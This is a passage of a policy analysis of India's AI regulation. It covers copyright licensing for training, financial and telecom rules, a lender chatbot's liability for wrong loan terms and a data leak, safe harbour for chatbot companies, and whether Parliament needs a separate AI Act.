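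The judge, however, concluded that needing licences from multiple sources would make developing language models economically unviable, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That objection only partly applies to DPIIT's plan, which would replace many negotiations with one compulsory licence. But the royalty would still be a new cost, and developers have less reason to accept it now that a court has provisionally found training lawful without payment. The AI Governance Guidelines suggested a third possibility, an exception for training, and a company planning a model today cannot know which of the three will prevail.

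### Rules for finance and telecoms

India's financial regulators have mostly dealt with AI by making the firms that use it responsible for the results. The clearest example is a binding 2025 rule from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the stock market. The rule makes the firms it covers responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, whether they built it or bought it, and for the security of investors' data.

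The RBI's binding rules reach a similar result without mentioning AI much. A bank or finance company that outsources its technology remains responsible for the service. A lender must give each retail borrower a standard statement of the loan's annual cost and charges before signing, and it may not later add a charge missing from the statement without the borrower's consent. For loans made through an app or website, the lender must store borrowers' data in India. If a contractor processes the data abroad, the foreign copy must be deleted within 24 hours. The deletion rule is a practical problem for any lender that wants to send customer conversations to an American model.

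In June 2026 the RBI also issued advisories on AI. They lack the legal force of an RBI direction, but a bank that ignored one would probably have to explain why at its next inspection. The RBI's guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model, is still a draft. An earlier version, from August 2024, covered models for credit decisions, whether the lender or an outside supplier built them. It called for a board-approved policy, independent validation before use, and results that the lender could explain and verify. A lender could test a supplier's language model by asking it questions, but could hardly check how the developer had trained the model unless the contract gave the lender access.

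The telecom regulator is at an earlier stage, having published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October 2026. Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, says that the draft starts from a set of seven, presumably the sutras of the AI Governance Guidelines. A final version would bind operators only if the regulator or the government issued it under a statutory power. The regulator used such powers in 2023, when it directed operators to deploy AI systems that detect spam calls and messages.

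### A lender's chatbot under current law

Suppose an Indian finance company puts a chatbot on its website in December 2026, using a language model rented from an American developer. The chatbot tells a customer that a loan carries 11 per cent interest and no processing fee, when the real terms are 16 per cent and a 2 per cent fee. In another conversation, it shows her another customer's name and bank account number.

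The first customer has a good case against the lender over the false terms. Lending is a service under the Consumer Protection Act, so she can complain to a consumer commission of an unfair trade practice or poor service. She can also go to the RBI's ombudsman if the lender does not resolve her complaint. The lender chose to let the chatbot speak to customers for it, which weakens any attempt to blame the software. A Canadian tribunal rejected much the same defence in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. Indian courts do not have to follow that decision, though they may find it persuasive.

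How much she can recover depends on the statement of costs that the RBI requires. If the statement gave the correct rate and she signed anyway, the lender will argue that she knew the real terms. Under the Contract Act of 1872, a misled party normally cannot cancel a contract if ordinary diligence would have revealed the truth. If the chatbot also filled in the statement and repeated its mistake, the lender would be bound by the terms it offered once she accepted them. The IT Rules do not help her in either case, because the chatbot's answer was text.

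The developer is much harder to pursue. She paid it nothing and has no contract with it, so she is probably not its consumer. The Consumer Protection Act makes manufacturers liable for defective products, but it defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which does not easily fit a language model on a remote server. She could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss. The RBI does not supervise the developer and can influence it only through the lender's contract. The lender could claim against the developer, although AI companies' standard terms usually disclaim accuracy and limit the companies' liability.

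The second customer can seek compensation from the lender under section 43A of the IT Act, because bank account details are sensitive data under the Act's 2011 rules. He has to show that the lender's security was negligent and that the leak caused a wrongful loss or gain. If nobody misused the number, he may recover nothing. The lender must report the leak to the RBI and, within six hours of noticing it, to CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. The IT Act does not generally require it to tell the customer.

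The developer's responsibility for the leak depends on what caused it. If the lender gave the chatbot access to its whole customer database, the developer may have done nothing wrong. If the developer's systems mixed up two conversations, the developer is more likely to be responsible, but the data security rules may not cover a foreign developer, because the ministry said in 2011 that they apply to companies located in India. CERT-In applies its own reporting rules to foreign companies that serve Indian users.

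From May 2027, the lender will be the "data fiduciary" under the DPDP Act because it decides why and how to use the customers' data. It will have to tell both the second customer and the Data Protection Board about the leak, and it could face a fine for poor security, but the customer will no longer be able to claim compensation under section 43A. The developer will normally be a "data processor", which handles data on someone else's behalf, and the Act makes the company that hires a processor responsible for it. If the developer used the lender's conversations to train its own models, however, it might become a fiduciary too, because it would be using the data for its own purpose.

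### Gaps in current law

Most of the gaps concern the companies that build general-purpose models. Whether Parliament should fill them with a new Act or with amendments is a separate question.

| Situation | Covered? | Main law or rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video of a real person on a platform | Covered | IT Rules, criminal law | Reliable ways to detect unlabelled videos |
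| False loan terms from a lender's chatbot | Covered, against the lender | Consumer Protection Act, RBI rules | A clear claim against the model's developer |
| AI tools used by securities firms | Covered | Securities regulator's 2025 rule | Direct authority over the developer |
| Leak of a customer's data | Partly covered until May 2027 | IT Act, CERT-In and RBI rules | A general duty to tell the customer |
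| Personal data in training sets | Partly covered from May 2027 | DPDP Act | Clear treatment of scraped data and trained models |
| Protected works in training sets | Partly covered | Copyright Act | A final court ruling or a decision on royalties |
| AI models for credit decisions | Partly covered | RBI rules on lending and outsourcing | Final guidance on model risk |
| AI in telecom networks | Partly covered | General telecom law | Final rules specific to AI |
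| AI-written text that passes as human | Not covered by labelling rules | None | A duty to label it |
| Safety testing before a general-purpose model's release | Not covered | AI Governance Guidelines, which are voluntary | A duty to test and to share the results |
| Serious AI failure without a security breach | Not covered outside regulated sectors | None | A duty to report it |
| Harm from a developer's model in another company's product | Not clearly covered | General negligence law | A statutory rule on how the companies share liability |

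## Deciding whether a separate AI law is needed

Parliament could fill these gaps with a separate AI Act or by amending existing laws. It could also leave them to regulators and voluntary commitments, which was roughly government policy until the end of 2025. By July 2026, Krishnan was talking about drafting legislation, although the government had not clearly explained what had changed.

### Government policy from 2023 to 2025

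In April 2023, Vaishnaw told the lower house of Parliament in a written reply that the government was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth, Deccan Herald reported. He acknowledged that AI could lead to biased decisions, breaches of privacy and questions about who is responsible for harm. He said government agencies had begun to standardise responsible AI and promote good practice.

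Even then, the government was not entirely consistent. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) drew on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. It notes that around the time of Vaishnaw's reply, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the IT Act, and that the blueprint mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". By late 2024, Vaishnaw had also proposed a "new AI law" to cover contracts between creators and publishers. Mohanty and Sahu could not see why the state needed to intervene in those contracts.

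MeitY departed most sharply from the April 2023 position in its advisory of 1 March 2024, which required platforms, with immediate effect, to get permission before offering under-tested AI models and to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes. After strong criticism from the industry, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the permission requirement applied to large platforms and not start-ups, although the advisory contained no such exception. MeitY dropped the requirement in a new advisory on 15 March.

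An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This claim is hard to check, and MeitY officials had an obvious reason to distance themselves from the advisory. But officials clearly disagreed about AI. One who helped frame the policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks, and a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention".

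Supporters of a law can point out that in this episode the ministry tried to introduce something close to a licence without asking Parliament. Opponents can reply that officials wrote a bad rule in a hurry, and that a bad Act would have taken much longer than two weeks to withdraw.

For the next year and a half, the government mostly kept to the lighter approach. *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) quotes Krishnan describing a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation" when he introduced the AI Governance Guidelines that November. On 16 December, Krishnan told a meeting of Assocham, a business association, that he was inclined to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", but he did not say what would make one necessary. *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, a news agency report in The Week, says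 he thought that data protection and intellectual property law already covered a fair number of the issues. He expected any new regulation mainly to help AI develop, but said the government would act if the technology caused harm.

### The parliamentary committee's report

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) on 30 March, two weeks before MeitY set up AIGEG. The committee's members come from both houses of Parliament and several parties, and its jobs include examining MeitY's work. It had held five hearings on AI since January 2025. Most of the report describes how ministries use AI, from forecasting solar power to detecting tax fraud.

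In the last numbered paragraph, the committee urged the government to "explore the possibility" of a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. It was worried about financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, and about women and children in particular. It noted that several countries already had binding laws against misuse, but did not name the countries or discuss whether the laws had worked.

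The committee therefore asked the government only to consider a law, and its concern, misuse, was narrower than the unified framework that officials described three weeks later. A law against misuse would mainly punish people who do harm with AI. It might not require developers to test models before release or decide how a developer and a lender share the blame for a chatbot's mistake. Ministries are expected to reply to such recommendations, usually within three months, but they don't have to accept them.

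The same paragraph recommends that the government consider age limits for "certain platforms". Some members of Parliament have since proposed bills on children's use of the internet. One would require parents to authorise social media accounts for children under 13. Another, from committee member Kartikeya Sharma, would restrict young people's access to social media at night. The bills mainly concern social media, not AI, and Nadkarni did not expect Parliament to take up any of them.

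The committee also hoped Parliament would soon pass a different bill, the Digital India Act. The Home Affairs ministry had told the committee that the government was drafting this Act to replace the IT Act and deal with emerging AI issues. The committee did not explain how it would fit with comprehensive legislation on misuse. The ministry's statement is weak evidence that anyone was working on the Digital India Act in 2026, because MeitY, not Home Affairs, is responsible for the IT Act, and the figures in the Home Affairs evidence run only to June 2025.

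In its evidence to the parliamentary committee, MeitY mostly defended existing law. It described the IT Act as "technology neutral", meaning that the Act applies to computers and software whether or not they use AI. It also told the committee about an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, set up in April 2024 to evaluate existing laws on AI and recommend amendments or new regulations. AIGEG received much the same task two years later. The coordination committee's findings would help show whether India needs a new law, but they don't seem to be public, and the parliamentary committee made no recommendation about them.

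### The change of position in 2026

Between 18 and 21 April, a MeitY official said a dedicated law was unnecessary for now because AI in India was still in an early phase driven by innovation, according to a report that Infinity Compliance reposted. The statement came within days of the first reports that AIGEG would push for a law. Less than two months later, the minister publicly took the opposite position.

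In an interview with the Press Trust of India on 11 June, Vaishnaw said that "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. Accounts of the interview differ on how firm he was. Nadkarni wrote that Vaishnaw thought India needed a new law specifically for AI, while The Pioneer reported that a new legal framework "may be required" and that the government was already in discussions with the industry.

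Krishnan followed on 3 July, at a cybersecurity event held by the Confederation of Indian Industry. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports him saying that Indian law on AI and cybersecurity had been adequate for "our initial concerns", which the ministry had met by making new rules under existing Acts. Now the government might need to think more deeply, he said, and "may need to make a new law". On 9 July, according to Nadkarni, he said the government would start discussions with different groups and begin drafting.

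Later that month, however, Jitin Prasada repeated the government's earlier argument, telling Parliament that the IT Act was technology-neutral and applied to AI. The two positions are compatible, because a law can apply to AI systems and still lack duties that the government wants.

Several explanations for the change have circulated, and officials gave only some of them.

| Possible reason for a new law | Did officials give it between April and August 2026? |
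|---|---|
| The IT Act predates modern AI | Yes, Vaishnaw in June |
| New rules under existing Acts may no longer be enough | Yes, Krishnan in July, without specifying what they fail to cover |
| AI companies should be accountable | Yes, an unnamed official in April |
| Advanced models create new cyber risks | Only in part; Krishnan mentioned cybersecurity, but no particular models |
| Deepfakes | No; Krishnan reportedly counted them among the concerns that existing law had met |
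| The law on liability is unclear | Not specifically; lawyers and researchers make this argument |
| The parliamentary committee recommended legislation | Apparently not |

The IT Act was already 25 years old in December, when Krishnan wanted to avoid a new law, so its age alone can't explain why he changed his mind over the next seven months.

Cybersecurity is a plausible reason for the planned law. In early June, the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. Nadkarni reports that a deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, said "Mythos-class" models also had the attention of the government and a forum of regulators. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The timing fits, and MeitY later blamed developments in advanced models for its late consultation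 paper. But Nadkarni does not connect the RBI's action with the planned law, and neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan is on record as doing so that summer.

Deepfakes are a less likely explanation, although most of the coverage mentions them. The full headline of Kumar's article lists them among the "fresh concerns" behind a new law, but the article itself gives them, along with "labour-related issues", as examples of the initial concerns that existing law had handled. The labour example is odd because MeitY has made no rules on AI and jobs.

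Nadkarni suggests that the government is testing whether its largely technology-neutral laws are enough to address the particular risks of AI. This is a sensible reading of Krishnan's remarks, but Krishnan did not describe a test or give any results.

### The case for a separate law

Vaishnaw is right that the IT Act is old, but old laws often work well enough. Indian courts still use the Contract Act of 1872 to decide disputes about online sales, and Parliament heavily revised the IT Act in 2008, including its safe harbour. Technology neutrality is a good defence of the Act's treatment of crimes, because breaking into a bank's computers is the same offence with or without an AI model. It is a less convincing defence of the Act's treatment of companies' duties, because the Act assigns many of these by role and has no category for a company that trains a model.

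This leads to the problem of liability. A lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's categories were "being stretched too thin" when people applied them to AI systems. An intermediary carries other people's content, and a publisher chooses what to publish. A chatbot company doesn't quite do either, because the model writes a new answer to each question and nobody at the company reads it before the user does. Prasada's position that a chatbot's status depends on what it does may be correct, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know before launch whether it has safe harbour.

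Users have the same difficulty. The agriculture ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that farmers hesitate to use AI partly because it is unclear who is liable if a system recommends, say, the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop fails. Courts could answer such questions case by case, but that would take years, and a farmer with a small plot is unlikely to pay for the first case. This argument for legislation is the hardest to rebut, but it does not settle whether the legislation should be a separate Act. Mohanty and Sahu recommended updating the IT Act's system of categories and intermediary liability.

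Deepfakes are a weaker argument for a separate law, because Indian law already covers them. The IT Rules require labels and quick removal, and the Home Affairs ministry told the committee that police use the IT Act's existing offences against deepfake pornography and AI-written phishing messages. Courts also order platforms to remove deepfakes. On 1 July, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts showing Raghav Chadha, a member of Parliament. On 5 August, the Bombay High Court did the same for material that falsely linked the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme.

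These two men had the money and connections to go to court, which most victims don't. According to Nadkarni, the Bombay judges asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with clearly abusive material without a lawsuit. The criticism is fair, but the IT Rules already set short deadlines for complaints about impersonation and nudity. The main problem seems to be that platforms don't follow the rules and the government doesn't enforce them. Paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms are a worse example. Researchers reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements continued to appear even after an investigation had exposed the problem. The material was already plainly illegal, so another prohibition would have added little.

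Existing law on the cyber risk from advanced models mostly deals with the attacker and the victim. Hacking is a crime, and the Reserve Bank of India can order banks to improve their defences. No Indian regulator clearly has the power to make a developer test a model's hacking abilities or limit who can use them. A new Act could create that power, but it would have less effect on a developer with no business in India, and very little on criminals who download a model and run it on their own computers.

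Many organisations could also do more to protect themselves. In a 2026 report that Nadkarni summarises, IBM, which sells security services, classified 26 per cent of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated. Only 32 per cent of the Indian organisations it surveyed reported using AI and automation extensively in their security. Breaches cost organisations without these tools an average of 316 million rupees, compared with 213 million for those that used them extensively. Better-run companies probably buy more of these tools and also suffer less from breaches, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, the figures suggest that rules for developers would solve only part of the problem.

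Some critics consider the present policy too weak. Sinha argued that the AI Governance Guidelines relied largely on industry regulating itself and were "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. The drafting committee had identified a lack of predictable and timely enforcement as a central problem, but in Sinha's view it offered little beyond telling regulators to be vigilant. It also recommended graded penalties while warning that accountability should not stifle innovation. Sinha's criticism was somewhat harsh, since the Guidelines also proposed a review of legal gaps and a new coordinating group. But AIGEG has published no such review, so the criticism seems stronger now than it did in November 2025.

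Some of the scholars and activists whom Mohanty and Sahu consulted in 2024 distrusted voluntary commitments, and one called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. Most of them nevertheless opposed a comprehensive AI law for the time being. One scholar thought a single law might lack the nuance and context that different uses require.

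An activist in the same study thought the government's own use of AI needed attention first, because it is more likely to affect people's legal rights. Sinha also complained that the government had avoided regulating facial recognition in public services. The Home Affairs ministry is rolling out a system that will add photographs of convicts and others in criminal matters, taken under the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, to a facial recognition database. In April, officials described a framework that would cover only AI companies. Such a framework might regulate the firm that sold the software but leave the police free to use it as before.

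A good statute would also limit the government. Without one, MeitY can use safe harbour to put pressure on companies. In mid-2026, it gave WhatsApp three days to explain why a new username feature should not lead to action under section 79, and asked the company to delay the feature in India while the ministry consulted. Nadkarni notes that this raised questions about whether safe harbour had in effect become a way of approving products before launch. An Act could specify when the government may delay a product and give companies a right of appeal. But it could also give the ministry wider powers and leave the limits to rules that the ministry writes, so this argument for a statute holds only if the Act itself sets the limits.

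### The case against a separate law

The usual objection is that a new law would burden start-ups. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a standalone AI law, and one warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". The interviews are anonymous and date from 2024, before the latest models and the government's change of position. Named industry bodies do not seem to have said publicly whether they support the 2026 plan, so it is unclear whether industry representatives all still hold these views.

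It is still reasonable to worry that a new law would burden small companies. A large company can hire lawyers and testers to comply, while a start-up with ten employees may have to take people off product work. The government would also be regulating companies that it supports. Under its IndiaAI Mission, it has selected twelve Indian teams to build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products run on. Some of these teams are small, and any duties on developers could apply to them as well as to OpenAI or Google.

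Parliament could reduce the burden of an AI law by exempting small companies or by applying the strictest duties only to the most capable models. Microsoft has called for laws aimed at "highly capable AI foundation models", and Google for rules in proportion to the risk of each use. Both can afford to comply more easily than their smaller competitors, which is a reason to examine the details of their proposals carefully, but not to reject them. The present uncertainty also costs start-ups money, because a small company that can't tell whether it has safe harbour needs legal advice.

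Overlap is harder to avoid. In December, Krishnan described India as "a country with many laws". A lender's chatbot is already subject to rules on banking, consumer protection and cybersecurity, and rules on personal data will also apply from May 2027. If an AI Act also required the lender to protect customers' data and explain its decisions, the lender might have to report one failure to several authorities and could receive different instructions from each. The Act could avoid some of this by imposing only duties that no other law imposes, or by letting compliance with the RBI's rules count as compliance with the Act. The government will have to resolve more of these conflicts in advance if it makes its framework more comprehensive.

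MeitY gave the committee another reason for caution. It listed the speed of technical change among the difficulties of regulating AI, because rules can become outdated or insufficient. Part of the committee's own report was already outdated when it was adopted. In it, the committee urged MeitY to speed up its draft rules on AI-generated content, although the final version had been in force for five weeks.

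The usual solution is to put general duties in an Act and leave the technical details to rules, which are quicker to change. But companies then have to wait for the rules to learn their exact duties, as they did with the DPDP Act. Voluntary guidance goes out of date as well. Based on the risks it saw in 2025, the drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate law, and within eight months the government was reconsidering that conclusion.

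On balance, the arguments support some legislation, especially on liability and on powers over the developers of advanced models, because existing regulators can't simply issue new rules on these matters to every company concerned. The arguments for one comprehensive law covering subjects such as deepfakes, data and finance are much weaker, because India already has laws on most of these subjects and often fails to enforce them.

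### A new Act or changes to the IT Act

Officials have not decided what form the legislation will take. According to Mohanty and Sahu, MeitY was considering amendments to the IT Act in 2024 because they would take less time than a new law such as the Digital India Act. In July 2026, Krishnan spoke of "a separate legislation". Nadkarni speculated that the government might still include AI in a wider revision of the IT Act.

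Amending the IT Act would be the simplest way to decide whether chatbot companies count as intermediaries, because that Act contains both the definition and the safe harbour. A separate Act would be a better place for testing duties or a new regulator, which have little to do with carrying other people's content. Replacing the whole IT Act would let Parliament do both, but it would reopen arguments about online speech, government blocking orders and cybercrime, any of which could delay the AI provisions for years.

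Parliament could pass a separate AI Act and use it to amend the IT Act, just as it used the DPDP Act to repeal section 43A of the IT Act. The AI Act would need to deal with section 79 in particular, which protects intermediaries "notwithstanding anything contained in any law for the time being in force". Unless the AI Act changed that section, a chatbot company that qualified as an intermediary could argue that its safe harbour still applied.

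## Defining which companies are covered and who is liable

When Parliament gave section 79 its present form in 2008, it had in mind companies that carry other people's emails, videos and sales listings. A chatbot company does some of that, but it also supplies text that no outsider wrote. Lawmakers drafting an AI law have to decide how to classify such a company before they can decide what it owes the people it harms.

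### How a company gets and loses safe harbour

A court deciding whether section 79 protects a company would ask roughly these questions:

1. Is the company an intermediary for this item? The IT Act defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company can be one for some of the material on its servers and not for the rest.
2. Did the information come from a third party? A news site may have protection for its readers' comments, but it has none for its own articles.
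3. What did the company do with the information? Either it provided only the system that carried or hosted the information, or it must show that it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content.
4. Did the company follow the IT Rules? Its duties include publishing terms of use, handling complaints and, if it offers tools for making synthetic content, labelling what they produce.
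5. Did the company forfeit its protection? It does so by conspiring in the unlawful act or inducing it. It also does so if it learns of unlawful content and fails to remove it quickly. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that only a court order or a government notice counts as knowledge for this purpose.

A company that loses safe harbour is not automatically liable. If a platform leaves a defamatory video up after a court order, the victim still has to sue and prove defamation, but the platform can no longer use section 79 as a defence.

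### Whether a chatbot can qualify

A chatbot company receives and stores its users' questions and documents on their behalf, so it is probably an intermediary for that material. If a user uploads a defamatory letter and shares the conversation through a public link, the company can claim the same protection as any file-hosting service. It is less clear whether the company is also an intermediary for the chatbot's own answers.

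The company could argue that users cause the answers by asking for them, and that nobody on its staff chooses the words. The Delhi High Court accepted a limited version of this argument in 2016, when it let MySpace keep its protection even though the site's software automatically reformatted uploads and added advertisements. But MySpace's users had supplied the songs. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction when asked about a schoolteacher, no third party has supplied that information. The company would probably fail at the second question above or, if not, at the third.

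Indian law is unsettled on whether active intermediaries can lose the immunity that section 79 gives passive ones. Supreme Court Observer, a website about the court's work, cites the MySpace ruling and a 2018 case about Christian Louboutin shoes as distinguishing between the two. But in a 2020 case between Amazon and the direct-selling company Amway, a two-judge bench of the court that decided those cases held that section 79 makes no such distinction. A chatbot company can use the 2020 ruling to argue that being active does not disqualify it, but it would still have to explain how its model's answers are third-party information.

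A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word and links to it comes closer to qualifying as an intermediary, because it does much the same job as a search engine, which the Act lists as one. A summary of that page is a less clear case, because the facts come from a third party but the wording comes from the chatbot.

The Calcutta High Court touched on the issue in a dispute about search results. IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, complained in late 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature left out links to its site but included its competitors. OpenAI had excluded IndiaMART because it appears on a US government list of "notorious markets". The court refused an interim injunction because leaving out a brand does not infringe its trademark.

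According to Mohapatra's July 2026 legal commentary *Generative AI*, the court also observed that language models generate new material and would therefore be "originators" under the IT Act. The Act defines an originator as a person who generates or sends an electronic message, or causes one to be generated or sent, and expressly excludes intermediaries. If OpenAI is the originator of an answer, it can't have safe harbour for that answer. Mohapatra also gives a reading that is hard to reconcile with this one, in which ChatGPT is the intermediary and the user is the originator because the model writes nothing without a prompt.

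Even on the first reading, the observation would not carry much weight, because the ruling was provisional and the court did not need to classify ChatGPT to refuse the injunction. The appeal might have produced a clearer answer, but the companies settled out of court. Justice Basak (2026), in *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors*, dismissed the appeal on 17 November because IndiaMART no longer wanted to pursue it.

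An article on the legal website Mondaq argues that a platform may remain an intermediary if it only gives access to an AI tool that a third party develops, deploys and operates. The article contrasts this with a platform's own AI, such as Grok on X. Another Mondaq article calls an AI credit-scoring platform a "potential intermediary", which seems doubtful because the credit score is the platform's own product, even though the platform may store a borrower's bank statements on someone else's behalf.

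### The government's answer to Manish Tewari

Manish Tewari, an opposition member of Parliament for Chandigarh, asked the government during the 2026 monsoon session whether generative AI tools and chatbots qualify as intermediaries, according to Outlook India. He also asked whether the government would write separate rules to distinguish services that carry other people's material from those that create their own.

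In his written reply of 29 July, Jitin Prasada said only that the answer to the first question depends on the service and its functions. Press accounts of the reply give no yes or no answer to the second. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, the government said it was consulting people on legal and policy issues and would put any legislation it considered necessary through the usual procedures.

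The first part of the reply is legally sound, because the Act's definition applies to each record separately. But in the second question, Tewari drew a workable distinction between carrying content and creating it, and Prasada could have said whether the ministry accepted that distinction.

The February amendments to MeitY's rules require intermediaries to label the images and videos that their tools generate, so MeitY seems to assume that some companies whose software creates content are intermediaries. If the courts decided otherwise, these companies would lose a possible defence but also escape the labelling duties. A new law could avoid this by imposing those duties directly on anyone who offers such a tool, whatever their status under section 79.

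### The review reported on 22 July

A week before Prasada's reply, Ojha reported in Business Standard's Hindi edition that the government was considering changes to safe harbour, AI companies' liability and data rights, along with a risk framework for new AI services. According to Outlook Business's summary of the newspaper's reporting, the government was looking for gaps in the IT Act and the AI Governance Guidelines. The topics included liability for companies that develop advanced models, synthetic media, consent for data use, and ownership of the data that AI systems process.

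The Indian Express reported the same day that MeitY was exploring a standalone law. Ease My Prep's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), which summarises that report for exam candidates, says the ministry had asked its cyber laws division to analyse gaps in the IT Act and two private-sector legal experts to draft liability frameworks. Neither the experts' names nor their drafts appear to be public.

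MeitY asked AIGEG and TPEC to find legal gaps in April, so it is a little surprising that the ministry's own division was doing this in July. The division may have been preparing material for AIGEG. The report is also consistent with MeitY writing the law largely by itself.

Outlook Business reports that the government is examining whether AI companies should "continue to receive" the safe harbour protection that intermediaries have. That wording implies they have it now, which is far from clear for a chatbot's answers. Removing it might therefore change less than it seems to. The change would matter most for the uploads and shared conversations that AI companies store for users, where they have as good a case for protection as any other host.

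Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), another digest of the Indian Express report, attributes the difficulty partly to the "editorial nature" of AI models. The comparison with an editor is limited because nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does. A fair liability rule would judge the company on how it tested the model and filtered its answers, and perhaps on how quickly it corrected a known mistake.

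"Data ownership" could mean several things, and the reports do not specify which the ministry means. The DPDP Act gives people rights over their personal data, such as correction and erasure, but does not make them its owners. For a lender's chatbot, the open question is whether the lender or the model's developer may keep and reuse the conversations, which their contract currently mostly decides. A rule on permitted uses would probably protect customers better than a rule on ownership, because an owner can sell the data.

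### Which companies a law could cover

A model may pass through several companies before it reaches the person it harms. The table shows these companies' roles in the lender's chatbot example, which now also includes a software firm and a messaging platform.

| Role | In the loan example | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The American company that trained the model | Training, safety tests and updates |
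| Adapter | A software firm that trains the model further on loan conversations | The additional training and its side effects |
| Deployer | The lender | The chatbot's task, its rate sheet and any human checks |
| Host | A messaging platform on which customers reach the chatbot | Access to the chatbot |

In April, officials spoke of companies that develop or offer AI tools. This clearly includes the developer, but the lender is a borderline case because its main business is lending. A law that covers every business offering a chatbot to the public would apply to airlines, coaching centres and online shops, but leaving them out would exclude the companies that decide what the chatbot is for. The Reserve Bank of India can supervise the lender's use of AI, but a coaching centre has no comparable regulator.

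One company can also have several roles. OpenAI both develops its models and deploys them in ChatGPT, so a law would work better if it attached duties to roles rather than to types of company. Adapters are the hardest to classify. A firm that retrains a model on a few hundred sample conversations has hardly made a new one, but extensive retraining can undo the original developer's safeguards. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat an adapter as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. India could adopt a similar test, but it would miss cases where a small amount of retraining does serious damage to the safeguards, as it sometimes can.

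The officials' description also included small language models. According to Nadkarni, eight of the twenty Indian model proposals the government has selected are for small models. A model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do to a customer, since a small model that quotes the wrong interest rate costs a borrower as much as a large one would. Size is more relevant to dangerous capabilities such as advanced hacking, which have so far appeared first in the largest models. Parliament could reserve the strictest duties for the most capable models and still let people claim compensation for harm caused by a model of any size.

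The officials mentioned only language models and chatbots, but many other AI systems make predictions or match records. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes predictive systems as relatively easy to supervise. That may be true for the company running them, but it is less true for a person who never learns that a computer assessed her. A law limited to chatbots would not help her.

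### Foreign companies and open-weight models

The DPDP Act already applies to some conduct abroad, and the IT Act covers contraventions committed outside India if they involve a computer in India. Lawmakers could therefore easily draft an AI law that formally applies to foreign companies.

Enforcing the law against a foreign company would depend on what the company has in India. A large American developer with Indian staff, customers and revenue has good reason to obey an order. A small company with a website and a few thousand Indian users may ignore the order or block Indian visitors. The IT Rules require the largest social media platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in India, and an AI law could require the same of large foreign developers, or require them to have a legal representative. It could also require insurance, so that a customer who won a case could collect from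 the insurer.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run the model. An Indian firm can use such a model without paying the developer, signing a contract or notifying the developer. If the developer has no office in India, an injured customer can pursue only the firm that deployed the model.

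The simplest solution is to make that deployer responsible. In January 2025, Vaishnaw said India would host models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on Indian servers. Whoever ran those servers could control access and keep user data in the country. A deployer that downloads a model can test how it answers questions about loans, but may have no way to find out which data the developer trained it on. Many small firms could not meet a duty to disclose that data, so deployers should have duties only over what they can check.

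The law could also put duties on the websites that distribute the weights, such as removing a model once officials find it dangerous, though people may have copied it many times by then.

### Government bodies

Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that an Indian AI Act should hold the state to the same standard as business. His main example is Samagra Vedika, a data system that the state of Telangana used to check who was entitled to welfare. A Hyderabad widow lost her subsidised rice because the system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car. Thousands of other families lost benefits, and to get them back they had to prove to officials that they were poor enough to qualify.

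Pattanaik adds that no law required an official to look at the case again. This is somewhat overstated, since the Constitution forbids arbitrary state action and the Supreme Court ordered Telangana in 2022 to recheck about 1.9 million cancelled ration cards. But the families needed their rice long before the order, and a duty to have a person review each case before cancellation would have helped them far more.

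His example also shows why the definition of AI matters. Samagra Vedika matches records across databases, so a framework for language models and chatbots would not cover it even if that framework applied to the government. A law meant to prevent such cases would have to cover automated decisions about people's benefits, whatever the technology.

The state's use of AI is likely to grow. Nadkarni reports that ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI after the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. Ministries will often buy their systems from private vendors. *India's Emerging AI Law*, an analysis by the examination coaching institute Anantam IAS, argues that the public authority should remain answerable for the system's legality and for giving people reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them.

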